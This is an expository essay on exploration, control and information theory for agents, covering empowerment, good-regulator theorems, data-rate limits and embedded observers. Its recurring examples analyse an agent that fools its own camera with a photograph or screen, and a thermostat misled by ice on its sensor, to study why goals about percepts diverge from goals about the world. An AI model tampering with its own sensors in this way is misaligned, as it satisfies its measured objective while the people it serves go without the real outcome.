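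One of the test worlds is a maze of 36 rooms where each of the agent's four actions usually moves it in a particular direction. Thirty transporters in the walls send the agent back to a base room. An agent that has already learned the nearby rooms may have to cross several of them to reach one where it can learn more, and one wrong step can send it back to the base room. If it considers only the next observation, it has no reason to set out. Little and Sommer find that when an agent's position restricts it this much, it has to coordinate its actions over time to learn efficiently.

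The best reward also depends on the purpose of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six rewards in many artificial environments. With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain were best at finding every state and at building an accurate model. Agents that sought novelty were best at visiting all states equally often, which matters if the environment may change. On each measure, agents that sought both did nearly as well as the best agents.

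*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) analyses how 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over played Crafter, a game like Minecraft, and compares them with artificial agents. The people played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or shown a score. Adults explored better than the agents trained on exploration rewards, which needed over a hundred times as many steps to reach similar performance. People who explored more successfully also had higher empowerment and higher state entropy, meaning that they visited a wider variety of states, but information gain showed no such relationship with success.

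This is weaker evidence against information gain than it sounds. Lidayan and colleagues approximated information gain with the logarithm of how often a player had tried each action in each state. That measures rarity, so a fair coin toss would score as highly as an informative experiment. They themselves suggest that players could score highly by trying many actions that do nothing. Most of their measures of successful exploration also count achievements, such as making a tool, which the game awards for changes under the player's control, so it isn't surprising that players with more control had more achievements. The study can show which quantities rise together, but not what the players were trying to do.

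Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves, and ten children said enough to analyse. Those who more often stated a goal, such as needing wood, reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. How often they asked questions made no detectable difference. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

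### What an agent should do with the information

Even an ideal information-seeker can learn only about differences that affect its percepts. An apricot agent whose only sensor is a camera gets zero reward for investigating whether the fruit is wax, just as it does for watching noise. It would have no reason to treat the difference as important, even though the client cares about it most.

If the agent can squeeze the fruit, it has a reason to find out whether the fruit is real or wax, but no reason to prefer either answer. When the two are equally likely, a squeeze provides one bit of information whatever the answer. Once the agent knows the apricot is real, it gains no information by leaving it on the plate, and it may cut the fruit open if it is still uncertain about the stone. Little and Sommer report that agents that had learned more efficiently were also better at navigating and collecting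 rewards. The experimenters supplied the destinations and rewards in those tasks.

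## Strategies that aim at control

Controlling a quantity means bringing it to a set value and keeping it there. A thermostat acts only to keep one quantity near a preferred value, and that quantity is its sensor reading rather than the room's actual temperature. An information-seeking agent, by contrast, has no preferred temperature for a room.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and then straps a bag of ice to its sensor, making it read 8 degrees too low. The thermostat still works correctly, so it runs the heating until the sensor reads 20 again, when the room is at 28.

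A better thermostat would overheat the room more. Suppose the heater holds the room above the outdoor temperature $T$ by $G$ times the gap between the target $r$ and the reading. If the room is at $x$ and the sensor's error is $d$, the reading is $x+d$, and the room settles where

$$x = T + G(r - x - d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{T + G(r-d)}{1+G}.$$

With $G = 9$, a fall of 10 degrees outdoors cools the room by only 1 degree, but the ice warms it by 7.2. With $G = 99$, the figures are 0.1 and 7.92. The room's temperature changes by a fraction $1/(1+G)$ of any change outdoors, and by a fraction $G/(1+G)$ of any sensor error, in the opposite direction to the error. The two fractions add up to one, so raising $G$ reduces the effect of the weather but increases the effect of sensor errors.

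### Behaviour as the control of perception

William Powers built a general theory of psychology on this kind of loop in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions near preferred values. In one of his demonstrations, two people hold opposite ends of a pair of rubber bands knotted together, and one of them has to keep the knot over a dot on the table. When the other person pulls back, the first pulls back equally far. The first person does this to keep the knot and the dot together in view, but someone watching only their hands would think the first person was copying the second.

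Powers's test for what a system controls is to disturb a quantity and see whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance. Opening a window cools both the air and the thermostat's sensor, so it can't show which of them the thermostat controls. Ice placed on the sensor cools only the sensor. The thermostat then overheats the air to bring the sensor back to its set temperature, which shows that it controls the sensor's temperature.

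People seem to be different. Someone who finds ice on a thermometer turns the heating down, even though this moves the reading further from 20. Powers could reply that this person is controlling a different perception, of how warm the room really is, based on several senses and some knowledge of ice. That reply preserves the thesis by counting beliefs about the room as perceptions. But controlling a belief is a model-based objective, and it leads to different behaviour from controlling a reading when there is ice on the sensor.

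Controlling the thermometer reading also controls the room temperature if the two stay close together whatever the controller does. If they never differ by more than half a degree, and the controller keeps the reading within half a degree of the target, the room stays within one degree of the target. An ordinary thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so it can't break this link, but a robot with an arm can break it by holding a bag of ice against the thermometer.

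### Which hidden quantities a controller can hold

A controller with a good enough model could discover the ice. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and, with the heating off, the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures shrinks by a tenth every hour. The sensor reads 20, and the controller turns the heating off for an hour. A room at 20 would cool by 2 degrees, while a room at 28 would cool by 2.8. The ice lowers the readings before and after by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the drop. If the reading falls by 2.8, the controller can conclude that the room was at 28 and that its sensor reads 8 degrees too low.

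This works only if the controller knows the outdoor temperature. If it doesn't, a room at 28 degrees with ice on the sensor and 0 outside looks the same as a room at 20 with no ice and −8 outside. Both rooms are 28 degrees warmer than the air outside, so they cool at the same rate, and their sensor readings always match, however the controller runs the heating.

Control theory has an exact condition for systems that follow known linear rules,

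$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad o_t = C x_t,$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the state, $u$ is the control action and $o$ is the reading. A mode is a pattern $v$ in the state that each step multiplies by a fixed number, so that $Av = \lambda v$. If $|\lambda| < 1$, the mode dies away without help. A controller that receives only readings can bring every starting state to zero exactly when each remaining mode meets two requirements. The actions must be able to influence it, and it must be detectable, meaning that $Cv \neq 0$, so that it shows in the readings.

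Suppose damp behind a wall grows by 10 per cent a day, and extra heating dries it out:

$$m_{t+1} = 1.1\,m_t - u_t.$$

The heating affects the damp, but the thermometer doesn't respond to the damp. A dry house and one that starts with a single unit of damp give the same readings, so the controller heats both equally. The difference in damp between them grows to $1.1^{50}$, or about 117 units, after 50 days, which means no controller can keep both houses dry.

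Some hidden quantities do not matter in this way, just as some hidden differences do not matter in partial monitoring. If the damp shrank by a tenth each day, the controller could ignore it, because only half a per cent would be left after 50 days. A controller can also detect a quantity that has no sensor of its own. If each unit of damp also cooled the room by 0.05 degrees a day, the controller could work out the amount of damp from how far the temperature fell below the predicted value.

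The goal in this example, a dry house, is an environmental objective, and the controller achieves it through readings because it knows what they mean. The condition assumes that the controller knows $A$, $B$ and $C$ exactly, that there is no noise, and that actions can be as strong as necessary. If the heater can remove at most 5 units of damp a day, it can't reverse the growth once there are more than 50 units.

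### How much sensor data control needs

A detectable quantity can still get out of hand if its sensor sends too little data. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum.

Take a quantity that doubles at every step before the controller pushes it up or down. At first the controller knows only that the quantity lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. Without sensor data, the interval is 2 wide after one step and 4 wide after two. Pushing shifts the interval but doesn't make it narrower. A reading of $R$ bits can divide the interval into $2^R$ equal parts and identify the part that contains the quantity. If outside disturbances add $\epsilon$ to the width at each step, the width $w$ changes by the rule

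$$w_{t+1} = \frac{2\,w_t}{2^R} + \epsilon.$$

With one bit per step, the reading cancels the doubling, but the disturbances accumulate and the width grows forever. With two bits per step, the width settles at $2\epsilon$. Any average above one bit per step, such as three bits every two steps, is enough to keep the width bounded.

No cleverer use of the data can get below one bit. After $t$ steps at $R$ bits each, the sensor has sent one of at most $2^{Rt}$ messages, so the controller has at most that many plans of action. Under any one plan, two starting points move apart by a factor of $2^t$. To end within a range of width $W$, they must therefore start within $W/2^t$ of each other. The plans together can cover the original interval only if

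$$2^{Rt}\,\frac{W}{2^t} \ge 1,$$

and if $R$ is less than 1, the left side eventually falls below 1 for any fixed $W$.

For a linear system with several modes, the rate must exceed the sum of $\log_2|\lambda|$ over the modes that grow, where $|\lambda|$ is a mode's growth factor per time step. The damp grows by a factor of 1.1 a day, so it requires more than $\log_2 1.1$, or about 0.14, bits a day. One yes-or-no reading a week is enough, since the damp less than doubles in seven days.

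The theorem assumes that the controller knows the rules, that the bits arrive without errors, that the disturbances are bounded and that the controller can push as hard as it needs to. The bits must also carry information about the quantity being controlled. If a photograph covers a camera's lens, the camera may still send millions of bits per frame, but none of them carry information about the plate.

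### What one bit of sensing can remove

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a bound that also covers nonlinear and random systems. They measure control by how much it lowers the entropy of the system's state. Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards, and $C$ the controller's setting, which may depend on a sensor. Then

$$H(X) - H(X') \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

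where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most entropy that the controller could remove without a sensor, from any starting distribution, and $I(X;C)$ is the information its setting carries about the state.

The limit follows from treating each setting separately. Knowing the setting lowers the uncertainty about $X$ by $I(X;C)$ on average. For any given setting, the controller performs a fixed action, which removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ more. Someone who doesn't know the setting is at least as uncertain about $X'$ as someone who does, so the total reduction can't exceed $I(X;C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}$.

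Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller should turn it off. The controller can press a button that toggles the lamp, or do nothing. Without a sensor, neither choice helps, because the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off. With a perfect sensor, the controller presses the button only when the lamp is on, which removes the full bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state.

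If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, its reading carries

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

about the lamp. The controller presses the button whenever the sensor shows the lamp on. The lamp then stays on, or comes on by mistake, with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The controller has removed 0.53 of 1 bit, exactly the amount the sensor supplied.

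A controller can't always reach the bound. Suppose it takes another reading after acting, again with a 10 per cent chance of error. This reading provides 0.21 bits of information. But if it shows the lamp on, the lamp is as likely to be off as on, so pressing the button doesn't improve the odds. The controller would have a reason to press only if a further reading also showed the lamp on.

The sensor matters so much here because the button only swaps the two states. If the lamp had a separate off switch, the controller could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without using the sensor. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about actions that bring different starting states to the same end state. The agent that replaced the fruit on the plate with one from a crate of real apricots relied on such an action.

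At the other extreme, every available action may increase the uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that steers the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1-x_n)$, by making small changes to $r$. When the map is chaotic, each step stretches a small interval of possible values by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ on average. The controller therefore needs at least $\lambda_{\min}$ bits of information per step to hold the process in place, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest $\lambda$ among its actions. At $r = 4$ this minimum is one bit, as it is for the quantity that doubles. The control method they simulated needed more than the minimum because it couldn't use the least-stretching action everywhere.

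*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* traces the idea to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a "demon" that lowers the entropy of a gas by using its knowledge of the gas's particles. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out that the bound covers a single action based on a sensor. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions.

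That extension matters because a controller can lower entropy and still fail at its task. A controller that always leaves the lamp on removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it off. The thermostat with ice on its sensor keeps the room very steady, but at 28 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than limiting entropy, and claim only that the ability to limit it is a prerequisite.

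### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, study agents that seek control without being given a target, such as the temperature someone sets on a thermostat. These agents try to reach states where their actions would have the most effect on what they later perceive. Salge and colleagues suggest that drives as different as making money, staying healthy and leading a gang may share this aim.

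Empowerment measures the effect as a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that a channel can carry reliably. The input is the agent's action $A$, or a sequence of actions, and the output is a later percept $O'$. In state $x$,

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O' \mid x).$$

The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so the agent doesn't have to act in the way that achieves the maximum. If the outcomes of actions aren't random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different percepts the agent can bring about. On an open grid where the agent perceives its position, four moves lead to four positions, which gives 2 bits. In a walled corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are only three outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits.

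Salge and colleagues put agents with this drive in a Minecraft-like world where they could move blocks. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different structures, each suited to its builder's body, although the drive's definition includes nothing about bodies or structures. The result depends, however, on sensors that show the agent's real position.

The apricot agent is worse off, since it gets more empowerment from holding up the photograph, which affects the final frame more reliably than fetching the fruit does. If the agent can only fetch the fruit or do nothing, the frame shows an apricot with probability 0.77 or 0.05 respectively, and its empowerment is about 0.45 bits. If it can only hold up the photograph or do nothing, the probabilities are 1 and 0.05, and its empowerment is about 0.86 bits.

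The agent can gain even more empowerment by putting a screen in front of its camera. Suppose it can arrange the room in ten ways that the camera can reliably distinguish, which gives it $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of empowerment. If the screen can display any one of 256 pictures, each producing a different percept, the agent has $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits. But the plate stays as it was whichever picture the agent chooses, and the choice transmits zero bits to the rest of the room.

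Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. An agent reaches that limit by controlling a screen that can display everything its camera can register, so no honest way of acting could give it more empowerment. Empowerment also led agents to explore badly in the alarm example, but the display there was at least part of the world they were meant to explore.

### Empowerment with partial sensors

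Salge and colleagues distinguish two ways a limited sensor affects empowerment. It may prevent the agent from knowing its present state, or it may show only part of the effects of the agent's actions.

In the lamp example, an agent has less empowerment when it is unsure of the present state. An agent that knows the lamp is off can choose whether it is on or off at the next step, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent with no idea whether the lamp is on has none, because the lamp ends up lit half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. If the agent uses the sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time before acting, but sees the lamp perfectly afterwards, it has 0.53 bits, the same number as in Touchette and Lloyd's bound. If it has to use the faulty sensor both times, it has 0.32 bits.

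Salge and colleagues observe that the agent reaches the highest possible value if it can distinguish the states in which its actions have different effects, even if it can't identify its state completely. For example, it doesn't need to know whether the lamp is red or green if the button works the same way in both cases.

When a sensor shows only part of the result, empowerment counts only the influence on that part. Salge and colleagues think a designer can use this. If the calculation includes only the agent's location sensors, the agent seeks influence over where it will be and ignores everything else. Early work on empowerment assumed instead that the agent perceived the whole state of the world. Empowerment then measures influence over the world itself, and the agent is no longer drawn to the screen in front of the camera, because it can still see the plate.

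A designer could aim for something similar by measuring the agent's influence on states of its model instead of on its percepts. If the model represents the screen correctly, the screen then gives the agent no influence over the modelled plate. But the agent still has no reason to put an apricot on the plate, because being able to deliver the fruit gives it the same influence whether or not it ever does.

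An empowerment-seeking agent also needs a model of what its actions do, and it can't learn a good one just by seeking empowerment. It tends to avoid noisy places because noise weakens its influence, and this protects it from the noisy television. But an unfamiliar place also looks noisy until the agent learns how the place works, so it may avoid that place too. Salge and colleagues note that the agent might do better in the long run by exploring there. They avoid the problem in their own experiments by giving the agent an exact model.

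### Does good control require a model?

The title of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 cybernetics paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", suggests that successful control guarantees some knowledge of the world. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and it is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

Conant and Ashby proved a weaker result than their title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem for the simplest of the best regulators, and notes that the original version assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Such a regulator's action is a fixed function of that state. If it chose at random between actions with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by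 always taking one of those actions. If the actions had the same outcome, choosing at random would make the regulator needlessly complicated.

A fixed function need not be a good model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it could assign the same action to every state. If such a function counted as a model, a heater that is always on would be a model of the room.

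In 2021, John Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by changing the regulator's task. His regulator gets only partial information about the state, and must store what it needs in memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Suppose it has to judge whether an apricot is real or wax, and one picture would make it 95 per cent sure the apricot is real while another would make it 60 per cent sure. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, it should accept in both cases, so its memory needn't distinguish the pictures. If accepting a wax apricot is three times as bad as rejecting a real one, it should accept only above 75 per cent, so it must remember which picture it saw.

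The same reasoning works for any two different beliefs, since there is always some bet worth taking under one but not the other. A regulator that does as well as possible at every task therefore has to remember everything its information implies about the state. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the regulator needs one because it has many different tasks, unlike a thermostat, which has only one.

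### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the good regulator theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that can't fully observe their environment. They do this by asking whether an outside observer could interpret the regulator as having beliefs.

A small thermostat shows how the theorem works. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heating is on and falls by one when it is off. The sensor reports "hot" at 21 degrees or above and "cold" at 19 or below. The thermostat switches off on "hot", switches on on "cold" and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts on at 19 degrees, the system goes round the same four combinations forever:

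| Heating | Temperature | Next heating | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | On | 20 |
| On | 20 | Off | 21 |
| Off | 21 | Off | 20 |
| Off | 20 | On | 19 |

Virgo and colleagues call a set like this a regulating set. It isn't empty, the system never leaves it, and every combination in it is acceptable. If $R$ is the set, an observer can interpret an agent in internal state $s$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states

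$$\psi(s) = \{\,y : (s,y) \in R\,\}.$$

The thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20 when the heating is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs also update consistently. If the temperature is 19 or 20 with the heating on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A report of "hot" leaves only 21, which fits the new belief, "20 or 21". Without a report, only 20 is left, and the thermostat returns to the vaguer belief "19 or 20", which is permissible because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They prove that the beliefs always update consistently in this sense if and only if the system never leaves $R$.

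The attributed model doesn't have to match the real environment. If there is ice on the sensor, an observer can still interpret the thermostat as believing that the temperature is about 20. The thermostat is doing its job perfectly, judged by those beliefs. Virgo and colleagues call this a "subjective" good regulator.

The model can also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change as suspects are ruled out one by one. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should begin designing every regulator by building a model. Their proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time, and the beliefs an observer attributes to a system depend on the observer's choice of boundary, goal and regulating set.

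Bodies often produce behavior that might seem to require a model. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* cites a two-legged mechanical walker that goes down a slope with no controller. Its gait comes from gravity and the shape of its legs.

### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. They assume that an agent succeeds at many goals that each take several steps, and show that its choices then reveal the probabilities that govern its world.

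Suppose fetching an apricot works with probability 0.8, and we want to estimate that probability from the agent's behaviour alone. We offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then succeed in at most 75 of its next 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed in more than 75. It can't influence how often an attempt works, so a competent agent presses blue, because more than 75 successes is the more likely result. We repeat the choice with higher thresholds. At 79 the agent still presses blue, and at 80 it switches to red, so the probability must be close to 0.8.

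In general, let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let $n$ be the greatest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle, and let its chance of success be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The estimate $\hat P$ then satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and at most 0.08 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, no method can put any useful limit on the probabilities.

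They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world, which Richens and colleagues list as a limitation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents that act at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half.

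The extension holds even for an agent whose percept is always the same. Such an agent can press the right button and then move at random, and it will eventually make all its attempts because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that it can achieve a goal without knowing it. But the agent can't have learned which button to press from its percepts, because they would be the same if fetching worked 30 per cent of the time. Its designer must have supplied that knowledge. The theorem shows what a competent agent's choices contain, but not whether an agent with those sensors could become competent by learning.

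Cifuentes also considers goals about percepts. An agent can be optimal for these goals without knowing the underlying world. The blind agent is again the simplest example, since nothing it does changes what it perceives. The guarantee that an agent has a world model therefore holds only if its goals are about the world.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

Most controllers have a single goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions from being told which policy is best in it. The answer is exactly

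$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

They assume that the agent sees the state, that its policy assigns one action to each state, and that the observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ such policies. Swapping the labels of the actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of worlds, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but $1/m^n$ of the possible worlds.

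In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy that is optimal for one goal can carry about 46 bits of information about the world. A full description of that world requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy leaves most of it undetermined.

The result is the same for every reward that varies across states, however easy or hard it is to earn. This suggests that the result reflects the number of choices in a policy more than the agent's understanding. It also depends heavily on the prior. An observer who already knows that the heater warms the room learns much less from seeing a thermostat switch it on when the room is cold. Harwood and colleagues leave partially observed worlds to future work, so the result doesn't yet apply to an agent that has to infer its state from percepts.

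### Steering something far away

A proposal in agent foundations treats causal distance as a mark of agency. Anything can be described as optimising its own behaviour, even a stone lying still. Something is an agent in a more interesting sense, according to the proposal, if its actions steer a variable many causal steps away. A thermostat controls a strip of metal a few centimetres away, while people often try to control things they can affect only through a long chain of causes.

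Suppose someone orders apricots for a dinner next month. The order passes through a website, a warehouse and a van. Most details of how the customer typed it are lost on the way, leaving only a short summary, such as the quantity, address and date. Information also comes back as a summary, in a delivery notice. The proposal treats these summaries as the agent's real actions and percepts. It then matters little whether we draw the agent's boundary at the customer's skin or at the keyboard, because the same summary crosses both.

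Distance doesn't distinguish goals about the world from goals about percepts, because both can concern distant outcomes. A reward that arrives next month is many steps away from the present action, and the path to it may or may not pass through the plate. Distance also doesn't have to appear in the agent's calculation. A goal about a distant state $x$ gives each present action $a$ a score, $\mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid a]$, and the agent can choose the action with the highest score. But not every way of scoring its own actions corresponds to a goal about something distant.

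## What changes when the agent and its sensors are part of the world

Someone who orders apricots for next month relies on the shop and the van, but her eyes also have to keep working, and she has to remember the order and be there when the van arrives. Most models of prediction, exploration and control take these last three conditions for granted, because they put the agent outside the world it acts on.

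Many of the limits apply even to an agent outside its world. Limited sensors alone prevent an agent from distinguishing observationally equivalent worlds, so Alexei, who plays his game from outside it, has this problem as much as Emmy, who is part of her world. But Emmy also has several problems that Alexei doesn't.

### What embedding adds

Emmy's eyes are objects, so the rule that connects the state of the room to her percepts can change. Partial monitoring assumes that this rule stays fixed, and the delusion box is an extreme case of the rule changing. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent "sensitive" to a state of the environment if that state changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. One of their examples is a simulated agent that has to find a resource to keep its sight sharp. A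 modeller can still describe this with the sensor rule $Z(o \mid x', a)$ by including the condition of the eyes in $x'$. But Emmy now has more to learn, because when an apricot looks blurred, either the apricot or her eyesight may be bad.

Her record of the past is also a physical state. A POMDP agent always has its true history, while Emmy has only what her memory contains now. Suppose she checks that a fruit is real and stores the answer as one bit, which has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each day. After 100 days the stored answer is right with probability

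$$\frac{1 + 0.98^{100}}{2} \approx 0.57,$$

which is little better than a coin toss. She has to treat her memory as one more sensor, pointed at the past, and other people can tamper with it as they can with a camera.

Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she could still have the right model, since a short list of laws and starting conditions might describe the whole universe. But she couldn't work out most of the consequences, so she might not know what her model implies about the plate.

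If none of her hypotheses is true, she can still predict her percepts almost as well in the long run as her best hypothesis does, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor has a bounded error. However, her estimates of hidden variables may be bad, and these variables matter more than the percepts for a goal about the plate. She may also get the causal structure wrong, and her beliefs may swing between hypotheses forever.

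The model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders read each map and deliberately build a different route, so no map that shows a single route can be accurate.

Finally, measuring an object is a physical interaction, so it affects the object. Squeezing an apricot bruises it, and photographing one requires light to strike it. People usually assume that the disturbance is small or that they can correct for it.

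Embedding can also help, because some facts about an agent affect it whatever its sensors show. A robot with a flat battery stops working even if its camera is pointed at a picture of a full battery gauge. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents that can break down permanently need accurate causal models of themselves and their surroundings, and may come to protect others they depend on. They also outline a framework for examining this. Even if they are right, the need for accuracy covers only things that affect the agent's survival, and an apricot on a plate usually doesn't.

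### An observer made of particles

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, work out what an observer can learn if its body obeys the same laws as everything else. Their world contains only classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, and nothing in it happens at random. So any limit on what an observer can learn, which they call an epistemic horizon, must arise because the observer is a physical system.

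An observer consists of some particles and a record variable (Gonda and colleagues' "manifest variable"), which specifies the features of the observer's physical state that count as its record. If the record is the particles' positions, two states with the same positions but different momenta carry the same information for the observer.

The observer also needs a measuring system to bring into contact with the object, and it may know something about that system's starting state. The set of possible starting states is called the ready state. For example, the observer may know that a pointer starts at zero but know nothing about its momentum.

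Take an object with position $q$ and momentum $p$, and a pointer with position $Q$ and momentum $P$. The observer knows that $Q = 0$. One interaction that the laws allow changes these values as follows:

$$q' = q, \qquad p' = p - P, \qquad Q' = Q + q, \qquad P' = P.$$

Suppose the object has position 3 and momentum 5, and the pointer's unknown momentum is 4. After the measurement, the pointer is at 3, so an observer whose record is the pointer's position knows where the object was. The object is still at 3, but its momentum has fallen to 1. If the observer repeats the measurement with a new pointer whose momentum is −2, the new pointer also ends at 3, and the object's momentum rises to 3. The observer can confirm the position as often as it likes, but each measurement changes the object's momentum by an amount the observer doesn't know.

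An interaction that moved the pointer and left the momentum alone would break the laws of motion. Classical mechanics assigns each pair of variables a number called the Poisson bracket, which the motion must preserve. For the position and momentum of one particle, $\{q,p\} = 1$, and reversing the order reverses the sign. The bracket is 0 for two positions, two momenta or variables of different particles. After the interaction, $p'$ and $Q'$ belong to different particles, so their bracket must be 0. Without the kick it would be $\{p,\, Q+q\} = -1$. The term $-P$ in $p'$ adds 1, which brings the bracket to 0.

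An observer that could also read its pointer's momentum would know the size of the kick, but it still wouldn't know the object's momentum. It can do better with two pointers. For a single object particle, an interaction that Gonda and colleagues construct for prediction can take this form:

$$q' = q + P_2, \qquad p' = p - P_1, \qquad Q_1' = Q_1 + q + P_2, \qquad Q_2' = Q_2 + p,$$

with $P_1$ and $P_2$ unchanged. Start again with an object at position 3 with momentum 5. Both pointers start at 0, and their unknown momenta are 4 and 7. The interaction leaves the object at position 10 with momentum 1, and the pointers at 10 and 5. An observer with a complete record of its own state reads 10, 5, 4 and 7. It can infer that the object is now at 10 with momentum $5 - 4 = 1$, and that it was at $10 - 7 = 3$ with momentum 5.

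So this observer knows the object's exact state before and after the measurement, but it has changed what it measured. Someone who repeats the procedure will find that the object started at 10 with momentum 1, which disagrees with the first result. An observer that can read only its pointers' positions gets 10 and 5, so it learns only the object's present position and its former momentum.

### Who can learn what

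Gonda and colleagues distinguish learning about the object's state before the measurement, learning about its state afterwards, and learning by a repeatable measurement, which gives the same result when someone performs it again. They also consider three kinds of record and three kinds of ready state, which makes 27 cases. An observer whose record never varies learns nothing in any of its nine cases. These are the other 18:

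| Initial information | Record of own state | Past | Future | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| None | Complete | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Partial | Complete | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Complete | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

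"Half" means that the observer can learn at most half of the object's variables, and only variables whose brackets with one another are zero. It might learn every particle's position or every particle's momentum, but never both for the same particle. This restriction resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Robert Spekkens assumed a similar restriction in a toy theory that reproduces some features of quantum mechanics, but here it follows from the observer's physical make-up.

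The surprising result, in the fourth row, is that an observer with a complete record of its own state can learn everything about the object's past and everything about its future, but can learn at most half of the object's variables by a repeatable measurement.

The proof is short. Let $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ be the object's variables that the observer learns. For each of them, some combination of the observer's readings has the form $r_i = Z_i + w_i$, where $w_i$ contains only pointer variables whose values the observer knew in advance. Because the measurement is repeatable, the object's new values are $Z_j' = Z_j + w_j'$, where $w_j'$ is also made up of variables it knew in advance. After the interaction, the observer and the object are separate systems, so the bracket between them is zero:

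$$0 = \{r_i, Z_j'\} = \{Z_i, Z_j\} + \{w_i, w_j'\}.$$

With partial initial information, the known pointer variables have zero brackets with one another, as the positions do. The last term then vanishes, leaving $\{Z_i, Z_j\} = 0$. An object made of $n$ particles has $2n$ variables, and at most $n$ independent ones can have zero brackets with one another. With complete initial information, the known variables include both positions and momenta, so the last term can cancel the one before it and this limit no longer applies.

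The observer can therefore overcome this limit by knowing its instruments better, but not by knowing itself better. If it knows its instruments fully and is big enough, it can learn everything about the object from a record of half its own state. An observer of $2n$ particles can record the complete state of at most $n$ particles this way.

This leaves open where the initial information comes from. In an earlier paper, the same researchers supposed that an observer could look at its own pointer and go ahead with the interaction only if the pointer was at zero. They now reject this explanation because looking and deciding must also be physical processes, and an interaction that depends on the pointer in this way can break the laws of motion. No process in their model can make a starting state better known than it was. They suggest that the information might come from the low-entropy beginning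 of the universe, through sources such as sunlight. Whatever an observer learns then depends on an assumption about its instruments that it can support with evidence but not prove, much as a Bayesian agent's conclusions depend on its prior.

### Why the future is harder than the past

An observer with no initial information can still learn about the past by swapping states with the object. The observer then has a perfect record of the object's old state, but the object is no longer in that state because it has taken on the unknown state of the measuring system.

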